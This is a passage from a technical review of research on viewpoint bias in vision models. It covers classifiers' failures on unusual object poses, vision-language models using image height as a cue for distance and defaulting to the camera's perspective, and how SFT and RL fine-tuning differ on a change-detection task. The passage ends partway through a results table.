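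A fuller grid could help simply because it contains angles closer to the test angles. To check this, the researchers started with the training cells nearest in angle to the test cells and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

It is less clear whether the gain came from a weaker correlation or from better coverage, because each added combination of category and viewpoint both makes the viewpoint less predictive of the category and shows the category from one more side. A further test gives some support to the coverage explanation. The *Biased-Cars* training images showed cars from the front round to the side, and the researchers also tested the networks on views from the side round to the back. No category had appeared from those angles, so training had not paired them with a wrong category. The networks trained on more combinations were also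 better at naming cars from these new angles.

Network design also made a large difference. Madan and colleagues compared a *shared* network, which uses the same layers for both tasks until the end, with two *separate* networks, one for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on combinations seen in training. The separate networks did much better on unseen combinations, even with an eighth as many units as a widened shared network. A unit is a single element of a layer, which responds more or less strongly to each image.

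### Units that respond to a category from any side

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues looked at individual units in the last convolutional layer. For each unit they recorded the average response to every cell of the grid and rescaled the responses to run from 0 to 1. A unit's preferred category is the one to which it responds most on average. If â is its average response to that category and ā its average response to the others, its *selectivity* for category is

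S = (â − ā) / (â + ā).

Its *invariance* to viewpoint is 1 minus the difference between its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. The *specialisation* score is the square root of the product of selectivity and invariance.

Suppose a unit responds to one car model with strengths of 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.6 from the five directions, and to the other models with an average of 0.1. Its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, its invariance is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and its specialisation is about 0.69. A unit that responds only to the front of that car has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialisation is 0. It is useful for the training images but not for images of the car from other directions.

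Specialisation rose as the training sets covered more of the grid, and it was higher in the separate networks. Accuracy on unseen combinations followed the same pattern. The differences were larger for invariance than for selectivity. In the shared networks, about half the units came to favour category and half viewpoint. Madan and colleagues suggest that sharing hurts performance because the common layers have to keep viewpoint information that would be better discarded when classifying by category.

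They describe this evidence as correlational. They did not, for example, make units more invariant and check whether accuracy improved. The experiments also used few categories, rigid objects and networks trained from scratch. A pretrained model may have seen the missing combinations before fine-tuning, so the same gap in the fine-tuning data could reduce its accuracy less.

### What larger models changed

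The best evidence on how scale affects viewpoint bias in image classifiers comes from Abbas and Deny (2022), *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They tested 38 networks on renders of 17 objects, each turned about one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points compared with nearly upright views, and the drops for individual networks ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. A version of EfficientNet with 480 million parameters, trained with 300 million images, had the smallest drop. A version with 66 million parameters, trained by the same method on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on less data. More data was not enough by itself either, since networks trained on 3.6 billion images did not beat the large EfficientNet.

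Abbas and Deny also rotated the background independently of the object. Rotating only the background made the weaker networks less accurate, so they had been using the background to recognise the object. The strongest networks recognised rotated objects better against a plain background than against a natural one that stayed upright. An upright background therefore made rotated objects easier for the weaker networks to recognise and harder for the strongest.

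The problem was much smaller on real video frames. On frames from CO3D, a dataset of videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects, the networks scored 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large datasets showed almost no drop. Walking around an object changes the camera angle but leaves the object in its usual position, so the videos contain few of the views on which these networks are weakest.

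Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also tested VLMs and human volunteers in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. Each question showed one object without a background and offered two names, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
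| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

SigLIP, like CLIP, matches images with text. The test was somewhat unfair to neural networks, because nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that an EfficientNet had got wrong. On the rest, the five classifiers still averaged only 80%, while people were almost perfect. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on unusual poses fell to 69.8%, close to that of the classifiers, but their mistakes were different from the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers seemed to rely on details, and all of them mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's legs.

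Compared with the classifiers, Gemini 1.5 Flash thus closed nearly all of the gap on this test, and GPT-4o closed about half. Scale doesn't easily explain this, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger of the two Gemini models, scored 96.6%. Ollikka and colleagues could not determine whether Gemini's advantage came from its training data or from the way it processes images. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with VLMs from 2025 or 2026, which may do better.

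*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) provides more recent, indirect evidence of viewpoint bias. It describes a method that generates other views of an object and passes a more typical one to the classifier. On the views that were hardest to classify, this raised accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%. The classifier could evidently recognise many of these objects, but only from more familiar views. The initial accuracy was low partly because the hardest views were selected.

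Image encoders still vary considerably in their robustness to changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests how well encoders' features can be used to outline objects seen from different angles than in the reference images. DINOv3, a recent encoder trained without labels, generally performed best. At the most extreme viewpoints, however, it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands, and SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, deteriorated substantially overall. These results cannot be compared directly with the earlier accuracies because the task was to outline objects rather than name them. Vision-language models (VLMs) also have trouble judging orientation, which is a separate skill. *RotBench* (2025) found that none of the VLMs it tested could reliably distinguish a picture rotated by 90 degrees from one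 rotated by 270, and *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that VLMs usually detect that an object has turned but not by how much.

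## How vision-language models use the camera's perspective as a shortcut

The camera's position affects where objects appear in a picture. When someone photographs a room from standing height, the far end of the floor appears higher in the picture than the near end. A VLM asked which of two objects is farther away can therefore often answer correctly by picking the one that is higher in the picture.

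Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, derive this from the simplest model of a camera. Suppose that the camera is at height H above a flat floor, looks straight ahead and has a focal length of f pixels. A point on the floor at distance Z then appears

d = f H / Z

pixels below the horizon. With H = 1.5 metres and f = 1,000, a point 2 metres away appears 750 pixels below the horizon, and a point 10 metres away only 150 pixels below it.

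For a point at height h above the floor, H − h replaces H in the formula. A lamp that hangs 2.1 metres above the floor, 2 metres from the camera, appears 300 pixels above the horizon. The centre of a chair, half a metre above the floor and 5 metres away, appears 200 pixels below the horizon. The lamp is higher in the picture even though it is closer to the camera. Above eye level the rule reverses, so the far end of a ceiling appears lower than the near end.

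### Depth questions on which the cue fails

Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two benchmarks by comparing how high the centres of the two objects were in the image. They called a question "consistent" if the farther object was higher, which is aligned with the shortcut "higher means farther", and "counter" if it was lower, which conflicts with the shortcut. They classed a question as ambiguous if the heights of the centres differed by less than 5% of the image height.

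| Benchmark | Aligned | Conflicting | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 976 (80.9%) | 129 (10.7%) | 101 (8.4%) |
| CV-Bench-3D | 363 (60.5%) | 65 (10.8%) | 172 (28.7%) |

EmbSpatial-Bench uses indoor scenes from 3D scans and a simulator, and its questions have four possible answers. CV-Bench-3D takes its images from existing vision datasets, and its depth questions have two possible answers. On CV-Bench-3D, a model that always picked the object higher in the image as the farther one would get 85% of the unambiguous questions right.

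The researchers tested three small VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters (Molmo-7B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B). All three did better on the aligned questions than on the conflicting ones. In EmbSpatial-Bench, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 54.7% on the aligned questions and 32.6% on the conflicting ones, where guessing would score 25%.

### What fine-tuning changed

Min and colleagues then trained each model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 80,000 to 2 million examples from five datasets of spatial questions. The table shows the gap in percentage points between accuracy on aligned questions and accuracy on conflicting ones.

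| Model and benchmark | Before | 80,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, EmbSpatial-Bench | 28.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| NVILA, EmbSpatial-Bench | 21.9 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, EmbSpatial-Bench | 22.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Molmo, CV-Bench-3D | 17.7 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| NVILA, CV-Bench-3D | 34.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
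| Qwen2.5-VL, CV-Bench-3D | 20.1 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the bias intensifies with more data even as overall accuracy improves. This is true of Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial-Bench, but not of the results as a whole. On each benchmark, only one of the three models had a larger gap after training on 2 million examples than before. On CV-Bench-3D that model was Molmo, whose gap grew by just 0.6 points.

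With so few conflicting questions, many of these changes could be due to chance. After the largest fine-tuning run, Qwen2.5-VL got 24.0% of the 129 conflicting questions in EmbSpatial-Bench right. The standard error is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 129) = 0.038,

which gives a 95% margin of about ±7 points. The fall from 32.6% to 24.0% amounts to 11 questions and could be chance on its own. The growth of the gap is more convincing because the model also improved on the 976 aligned questions. If we treat the four scores as independent samples, the gap grew by 14.8 points, give or take 12. By the same calculation, NVILA's gap on CV-Bench-3D shrank by 31 points, give or take 14. The other four changes between the original models and the 2-million-example versions are within the margin of error. Of the two changes that stand out, one is therefore a clear increase in the gap and the other a clear decrease.

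Fine-tuning can also narrow the gap between a model's accuracy on aligned and conflicting questions by making the model worse, even though a smaller gap might suggest less bias. On CV-Bench-3D, Qwen2.5-VL's gap shrank because its aligned accuracy fell from 75.5% to 62.0%, while its conflicting accuracy barely moved and ended at 53.8%, close to guessing. NVILA's gap on the same benchmark shrank because its conflicting accuracy rose from 40.0% to 93.8%, more than its aligned accuracy, which rose from 74.4% to 97.2%.

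On EmbSpatial-Bench, the gaps of Molmo and NVILA first grew and then shrank. After 80,000 examples, NVILA got only 15.5% of the conflicting questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably biased towards wrong answers. By 2 million examples, its score had risen to 41.1%. The largest training set also had a different composition, so the later improvement may not be due to its size alone. In the smaller sets, each of the five datasets supplied a fifth of the examples. In the largest, the share of SAT, a dataset of simulated apartments, dropped to 9%, and that of SPAR-7M, which uses indoor 3D scenes, rose to 30%.

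### Moving objects without changing their distance

Conflicting questions may also be harder for reasons other than the height cue. For instance, they may more often involve small objects on shelves or objects partly hidden behind furniture. Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated images in which they could change an object's height in the picture without changing its distance.

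Each image shows the view straight down a corridor with a square cross-section. Two objects, each a sphere or a cube, sit on its inner surfaces at fixed distances from the camera. The researchers moved each object through 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling. The farther object appears higher in the image when both are on the floor and lower when both are on the ceiling. They rendered each of the 256 combinations of positions 12 times with random colours, shapes, sizes and lighting. They asked the model four yes-or-no questions about each image, chosen so that always answering "yes" would score 50%.

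They scored the models in two ways. The main score is the probability that the model gives to the right answer when only "yes" and "no" count. The probability of "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_Yes − ℓ_No)),

where ℓ_Yes and ℓ_No are the model's raw scores for the two words. The other method simply counts right answers. The table shows the gap between aligned and conflicting images under each method, on a scale where 1 means 100 percentage points.

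| Model | By probability, before | By probability, 2 million | By answers, before | By answers, 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 0.078 | 0.073 | 0.284 | 0.121 |
| NVILA | 0.033 | 0.127 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.416 | 0.295 | 0.310 | 0.346 |

Every gap in the table is positive, but for NVILA and Qwen2.5-VL the two scoring methods give conflicting results on whether fine-tuning widened it. A model that slightly favours the wrong answer loses little under the probability score but gets no credit when only its final answer is scored. SpatialTunnel therefore also gives no clear support to the claim that more data strengthens the bias.

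The images provide good evidence that height itself affects the answers. After fine-tuning on 2 million examples, Qwen2.5-VL answered 68.1% of the questions correctly on aligned images and 33.5% on conflicting ones, where guessing would score 50%. The objects were at the same two distances in both cases, so differences in distance cannot explain why the model scored so far below chance on the conflicting images.

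Min and colleagues found a similar effect with size. They varied the two objects' sizes so that the farther one ranged from a third of the nearer one's size to three times its size. Before fine-tuning, Molmo's probability score was 0.057 higher when the farther object was smallest than when it was largest. After fine-tuning on 2 million examples, this difference had grown to 0.246, and NVILA's had grown from 0.043 to 0.207. Both models had started close to guessing, though, which left little room for a difference. Fine-tuning made both models better at judging depth overall, but they improved most when the farther object was smaller. When it was larger, which made size a misleading cue, Molmo's score still rose from 0.553 to 0.643 and NVILA's from 0.487 to 0.689.

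### Larger models in the tunnel and in furnished rooms

Larger models did much better on SpatialTunnel. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 94.8% on aligned images and 88.0% on conflicting ones, a gap of 6.8 points. GPT-5.2 was right 61.3% of the time in its default setting, with a gap of 12.0 points. Turning on its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, raised its accuracy to 95.3% and reduced the gap to 5.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on conflicting images than on aligned ones.

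On the indoor scenes in EmbSpatial-Bench, however, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3% on aligned questions and 41.7% on conflicting ones. This 31.6-point gap is larger than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's before fine-tuning. The conflicting score has a margin of error of about ±9 points, far too small to account for the gap. RoboRefer-2B, a version of NVILA that other researchers trained on more than 20 million examples, some with depth measurements, shows the same contrast between benchmarks. Its gap was only 0.046 on SpatialTunnel but 27.3 points on EmbSpatial-Bench.

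The contrast has at least two possible explanations. The corridor contains two simple objects and strong perspective lines, so a capable model may judge distance there without relying on height, yet still rely on height in a cluttered room. Or the conflicting questions about rooms may be harder for reasons mostly unrelated to height. Results on EmbSpatial-Bench can't show which explanation is right, because its aligned and conflicting questions show different objects in different places. Either way, a small gap on SpatialTunnel does not guarantee good results in furnished rooms. Qwen3-VL-235B's gap on CV-Bench-3D was 7.3 points, so the large gap doesn't appear on every benchmark with realistic scenes.

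### Comparing the directions for "above" and "far"

Min and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the models. Each layer of a VLM turns its input into lists of numbers, called hidden states. The researchers gave a model the same image with two versions of a question, such as "Is A above or below B?" and "Is B above or below A?", and subtracted one hidden state from the other. Since the image and the objects are the same, the difference should mainly reflect the change in the relation. They averaged these differences over many images to get a direction μ for each of "above", "below", "far" and "close".

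The cosine of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers combined four cosines into an index of what they call *vertical-distance entanglement*:

VD-EI = ¼ [cos(μ_above, μ_far) + cos(μ_below, μ_close) − cos(μ_above, μ_close) − cos(μ_below, μ_far)].

In these models, "above" and "below" point in nearly opposite directions, as do "far" and "close", so the index is roughly the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". A value of 0 would mean the model represents height and distance independently. After 2 million examples, NVILA's value was 0.550, or an angle of about 57 degrees.

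The index was positive in every model with a reported value, so height and distance overlap in the models' representations. But the index doesn't correspond closely to the models' errors. Fine-tuning on 2 million examples raised Molmo's index from 0.279 to 0.474, while its gap on EmbSpatial-Bench fell slightly. NVILA's index hardly changed, from 0.539 to 0.550, although its gap on CV-Bench-3D almost disappeared.

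Another measure, *distance coherence*, did better. It is the average cosine between the individual difference vectors for distance, after reversing those for "close", and it is high if the model represents "farther" similarly across images. When the researchers measured it on SpatialTunnel, it correlated with accuracy on the conflicting questions in EmbSpatial-Bench (0.759) and CV-Bench-3D (0.804). However, most of the models compared are fine-tuned versions of the same three, so they are not independent cases. The correlation also doesn't show that a more coherent representation made the models more accurate. Testing that would require changing the representation directly and seeing whether the answers improved.

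### When it makes sense to follow the cue

How high an object appears in the picture is real evidence of its distance, and people use it too. If a model cannot judge depth reliably in other ways, relying on height will often be its best option, as in the earlier example where the intended cue was noisy.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, checked whether models rely too much on height as a cue that an object is farther away. On the unambiguous questions in CV-Bench-3D, the farther object is the higher one 84.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the higher object as the farther one equally often, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so 81.6% of the time. They conclude that the models use the cue but do not overuse it.

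This can happen even when accuracy differs greatly between the aligned and conflicting questions. Suppose a model gets 30 of the 363 aligned questions and 30 of the 65 conflicting ones wrong. It follows the cue on 333 aligned questions and 30 conflicting ones, a total of 363, which is exactly how often the cue is right. Yet it scores 92% on the aligned questions and 54% on the conflicting ones. A model can therefore match the overall frequency without being able to recognise the pictures in which the cue fails.

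Cui and colleagues also traced where the models get the height cue. A VLM's image encoder divides the picture into small patches and attaches codes for each patch's row and column. The researchers reversed the row codes without changing any pixels, so patches at the top of the picture were labeled as being at the bottom. This changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's depth answers on a held-out half of the CV-Bench-3D questions, compared with 19.7% when they reversed the column codes. Reversing the row codes changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the height cue and 17.2% of those that had gone against it.

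Among the answers that changed, randomly shuffling the row codes moved almost as large a share away from the cue as reversing them did. If the model simply read height from the codes, shuffling should not have had the same directional effect. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs intact row codes to use the cue, but not that reversing the codes reverses its judgement of distance. The effect was weaker in the 3B model, and the pattern did not reappear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

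### Taking another observer's view

A VLM can also rely on the camera's view when the question is about another person's view. Left and right in the picture match those of a person facing away from the camera, but are swapped for a person facing it. A model that always answers from the camera's position is therefore correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with FlipSet in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*. Each image shows a printed card with a toy monkey behind it, and the model has to choose what the monkey sees on the card. If the card reads "81", the options are "18", which the researchers count as correct, "81", which is the camera's view, and two other wrong answers. They tested each model on all 28 cards, with the options in 12 different orders for each card.

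The 103 models averaged 8.96% accuracy, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 33.9%. According to the abstract, roughly three quarters of the errors repeat the camera's view. In the detailed results, however, such answers make up 75.88% of *all* answers, which is about 83% of the errors. The models were all publicly available and had at most 90 billion parameters, so larger or newer ones may do better.

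Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same images. In the first, the models had to say whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's, and they were right 90.4% of the time. In the second, they had to work out what the card would look like after a half turn, without any mention of the monkey's view, and they scored only 26.1%. On FlipSet itself they scored 10.3%. The researchers conclude that the models have both abilities but fail to combine them. Most of the models, though, scored so close to chance on rotation that they had little rotation ability to combine. The argument is stronger for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 100% on the first task and 50.5% on rotation, but only 33.9% on FlipSet.

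FlipSet's answer key is also flawed. The card stands upright and the monkey faces its back, so the monkey would see either a blank surface or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image. The key instead uses text rotated 180 degrees, as someone across a table would see a card lying flat. For a card with the letter "q", one model chose "p" because the monkey was looking from the opposite side. That is the correct mirror image, but it counts as an error because the answer in the key is "b". Such cases cannot explain why the models repeated the camera's view so often, but they make the accuracy figures hard to interpret.

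### Supplying the observer's orientation

In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) taught a VLM to work out which way the observer faces before answering. They added about 700 tokens to the vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5-13B. One set, called embodiment tokens, gives the positions of a person's shoulders and hips and the direction the torso faces. For example, if the right shoulder is to the right of the left one in the image, the person is facing away from the camera. Another set, called rotation tokens, gives the position and direction of any object, so it also works for animals and chairs.

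The model was fine-tuned on 18,000 examples of producing embodiment tokens and 400 of answering questions with them. For rotation tokens, it was fine-tuned on 20,000 and 1,300 examples, respectively. The main test shows a computer-generated figure at various angles. Before fine-tuning, the model was always right when the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera and always wrong when it faced the other way. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on figures facing the other way to between 95% and 100% with embodiment tokens, depending on the source of the body positions, and to 80% with rotation tokens.

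The special tokens contributed less than these numbers suggest. Leonard and Murray also trained models with the same information written in ordinary words, and those models scored 85% and 80% on the figures that faced the other way. Most or all of the gain therefore came from the information and the training examples.

On photographs, embodiment tokens raised accuracy from 14% to about 85% for people facing the camera, but lowered it from 83% to 58% for people facing away. The model may have learned to swap left and right too readily. The drop is very uncertain, because the published scores fit a test with only 12 photographs of people facing away, which would mean the model got just three more wrong.

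Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, leave the VLM's parameters alone and do the change of viewpoint outside it. "Allocentric" here means relative to something in the scene rather than to the camera. Other programs locate the objects, estimate their 3D positions and determine which way the reference person or object faces. The system then takes a position p, subtracts the position o of the reference person and expresses the result along that person's own axes:

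p′ = Rᵀ (p − o).

The columns of R are the person's right, down and forward directions. Suppose a man faces the camera with a bag one metre to his side, on the left of the picture. Relative to him, the bag is at −1 along the camera's rightward axis. His own right points the opposite way, so the bag's coordinate along it is +1. The VLM receives these coordinates as text, without the image, and only has to read off that the bag is on his right.

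This raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.0 points in four VLMs, averaged over six kinds of allocentric question. GPT-4o, for example, went from 39.8% to 50.8%, compared with about 34% for guessing. Accuracy on questions from the camera's own viewpoint also rose, by 2.2 to 8.3 points. Even the best combination still got about half of the allocentric questions wrong. Errors in locating the objects or estimating their orientation could account for some of these wrong answers, since the VLM can only work with the coordinates it receives.

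### Is the training data the cause?

These studies show that many VLMs favour the camera's perspective, but none shows that a skew in the original training data produced the bias. Min and colleagues come closest. Within each family, they started from the same model and changed only the fine-tuning data, so the data evidently affected the size of the gap. But they varied the amount of data and, in the largest set, the mixture, not how often height agreed with distance. Their results also cannot explain the gaps that the models had before fine-tuning. The skew in the two benchmarks makes a similar skew in ordinary training images plausible, but it was measured only in test questions.

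For questions about another observer's viewpoint (allocentric questions), *Allocentric Perceiver* suggests a different problem with the data. A caption such as "the bag is to the left of the man" may mean the picture's left or the man's left, and captions rarely specify which. A model that learns mostly from captions written from the camera's viewpoint would come to treat that viewpoint as the default. As evidence, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the images. Its accuracy fell by 14.8 points on questions from the camera's viewpoint but rose by 1.1 points on allocentric ones. The images therefore did not help the model with allocentric questions, as one would expect if the camera's view misled it. However, a model that had never learned to rotate a scene might produce the same result, whatever captions it was trained on. The researchers did not examine the captions or train a model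 on unambiguous ones.

Their comparison of models that other groups had fine-tuned for spatial tasks also fits an explanation based on training data. SenseNova-SI-1.1-7B scored 11.0 points higher than its base model on allocentric questions and 3.4 points lower on questions from the camera's viewpoint. RoboBrain2.0-32B scored 1.0 point lower than its base model on allocentric questions and 4.8 points higher on camera-viewpoint questions. Each model improved on what its developers had emphasised in training, but the two also differ in size and training method.

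FlipSet tested only trained models, so it offers no evidence about what causes the bias. Leonard and Murray show that suitable training can largely remove the bias on their main test, and larger datasets such as Viewpoint-100K are also designed to teach models how views relate. But fixing the bias doesn't show what caused it, since new examples could teach a missing skill whatever the reason it was missing. To establish the cause, researchers would need to train copies of one model on datasets that differ only in how often the camera-based cue gives the right answer.

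## Fine-tuning on one viewpoint and testing on others

Researchers can also study the extreme case of viewpoint skew by fine-tuning a model only on pictures from one camera position and testing it on pictures from others. Two groups have done this with a task in which the model is given a first and a last picture of a scene and has to name what changed. Both trained some models with SFT and others with RL, so their results also bear on whether the training method affects how much a model depends on its training viewpoint.

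### Naming what changed between two pictures

The scenes come from TRANCE, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In *STAR-R1*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used questions with one to four changes, each to the colour, shape, size or material of one object. Each question numbers every object in the first picture and lists its attributes. A complete answer might be that object 3 turned grey and became glass. The model gets credit only if it has every change right.

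The first picture in each pair comes from a central camera. The last comes from the same camera in centre-centre pairs and from a camera to one side in centre-left and centre-right pairs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,000 centre-centre pairs and tested it on 4,500 pairs of all three kinds. Judging by the overall scores, a third of the test pairs were centre-centre.

For SFT, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the list of changes. For RL, they told it to reason in writing before answering. It generated eight answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A fully correct change earned 5 points, the right object and attribute with a wrong value earned 1.5, and the right object alone earned 0.5. The model lost a point for each change that did not match the last picture. If its list was too short, it also lost a point for each missing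 change. Without the penalty for mismatched changes, it learned to list every possible change.

| Training | Centre-centre | Centre-left and centre-right |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.2% | 30.9% |
| RL | 76.3% | 53.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 87.7% | 36.5% |

RL scored 8 points lower than SFT on the familiar viewpoint and 23 points higher on the new ones. With about 3,000 test pairs from the new viewpoints, the standard error of those scores is below 1 point, so the choice of test questions cannot explain the gap. However, the paper gives no results from repeated training runs. RL's accuracy still fell by 22 points when the camera moved, so it did not remove the dependence on viewpoint.

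### How the two models match objects

To find the changes, a model must first match the objects in the last picture to those in the first. Neither the camera nor the objects moved in the training pairs, so matching objects by position was a shortcut that always worked. When the second camera stands to one side, the same object appears somewhere else in the picture.

In one published example, the SFT model makes the errors expected from this shortcut. A medium yellow metal sphere turned grey and became glass, and nothing else changed. The last picture came from the left camera, and the model reported four changes to three objects.

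| Object in the first picture | Object the model confused it with in the last picture | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Medium yellow metal sphere | Medium yellow metal cylinder | Became a cylinder |
| Medium brown rubber sphere | The sphere that was now grey glass | Turned grey and became glass |
| Large brown rubber sphere | Medium brown rubber sphere | Became medium-sized |

Each change the model reported is a real difference between two objects, but the model had paired the wrong objects. The RL model instead checked all seven objects by their descriptions. It found that six still matched the list in the question and that the yellow sphere was now grey glass. This method works from any camera position if the objects are visible and few of them have changed.

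The SFT model wrote no such comparison and only listed its answer. The RL model compared all the objects in 67% of centre-centre cases and in 81% of cases with a new viewpoint, although its training included no new viewpoints and the question did not mention one. Li and colleagues consider these comparisons the main reason for the RL model's better results. They do not report how many of the SFT model's errors come from matching by position, or whether the RL model was more accurate when its comparison was complete.

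RL training after SFT did little to undo the effect of SFT. On average, the SFT model compared 3.3 fewer objects than the scene contained. After RL, the shortfall was still 3.0, and accuracy on new viewpoints had risen by less than 6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that SFT had already set how the model answered, so RL could adjust it only slightly.

### A second experiment with the same camera split

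Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-RFT*, built a larger dataset from TRANCE, with 60,000 centre-centre pairs for training and 6,000 test scenes, each shown from all three cameras. They trained two older models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B, in four ways: SFT on answers alone, SFT on answers with written reasoning steps, RL alone, and SFT on 1,600 examples with written steps followed by RL. The last column averages the scores for the left and right cameras, which were close.

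| Model and training | Centre-centre | New viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, SFT on answers | 77.4% | 49.8% |
| 2B, SFT on written reasoning | 64.4% | 43.0% |
| 2B, RL alone | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| 2B, short SFT on reasoning, then RL | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| 7B, SFT on answers | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| 7B, SFT on written reasoning | 81.3% | 47.9% |
| 7B, RL alone | 67.7% | 56.7% |
| 7B, short SFT on reasoning, then RL | 80.0% | 59.0% |

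RL alone again lost less accuracy than SFT when the viewpoint changed. But on the new viewpoints, its answer accuracy was only 2 points higher than SFT's with the 7B model, and 16 points lower with the 2B model. Combining SFT and RL worked best on new viewpoints at both sizes.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why RL's lead shrank from 23 points to 2. Tan and colleagues also included changes of position, so an object's place in the picture did not always identify it in training, and SFT may have relied less on position. Their training set was more than six times as large, and the models, reward and scoring rule were different.

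Some of the drop on new viewpoints is not due to this fine-tuning, because pairs with a moved camera are evidently harder in themselves. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and it scored 42.6% on centre-centre pairs and 29.2% on the others, losing nearly a third of its accuracy. The 7B model trained on bare answers lost almost exactly a third. In *STAR-R1*, the SFT model lost 63% of its accuracy, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone.

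The reward also affects accuracy, but the two papers' results seem to conflict on whether partial credit helps. Li and colleagues' model reached 61.4% on all test pairs combined when trained with partial credit, compared with 54.5% when the reward depended only on whether the whole answer was right. Tan and colleagues found that partial credit helped the 7B model slightly on centre-centre pairs but cut its accuracy on new viewpoints from 59.0% to 52.9%. Penalising partly correct changes raised accuracy on new viewpoints to 64.0%. Tan and colleagues' models had already been through a short round of SFT and could often produce complete answers, whereas Li and colleagues started from a model that got only 3.8% of the test questions right. Partial credit may be more useful when complete answers are rare, but neither group tested this.

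### Why the reward cannot explain the difference by itself

On *STAR-R1*'s centre-centre pairs, matching objects by position gives the same answers as matching them by description, so both methods earn the same reward, even though only matching by description works from other cameras. If RL led the model to match by description, it must be because that method was easier to reach from where the model started.

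The two kinds of training probably made different methods easy. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least sometimes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could already describe objects, and the question supplied a written list to compare them with. The RL training also included the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should help preserve such abilities. SFT on bare answers gave the model no room to write out a comparison, so it had to match the objects internally, and position may be an easier cue to use for that.

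Tan and colleagues' models did worse on new viewpoints after SFT on written reasoning than after SFT on answers alone. Much of that reasoning came from stronger models, and all of it described centre-centre pairs. A model can learn to imitate the wording of a comparison without learning to make comparisons that hold when the camera position changes.

### Training on examples of medium difficulty

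Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that RL's advantage comes from the examples it learns from. Their argument starts from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the RL method that both TRANCE experiments used. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, and answer k with reward r_k receives the weight

A_k = (r_k − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ),

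where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the question contributes almost nothing to training. With GRPO, the model therefore learns mainly from questions it gets right only some of the time. In SFT, by contrast, the hardest examples produce the largest gradients.

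Lu and colleagues turned this into a rule for selecting SFT data. They had the model answer each training question eight times and called the question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of easy, medium and hard questions. In one test, the models named objects from 100 ImageNet categories. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

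| SFT examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
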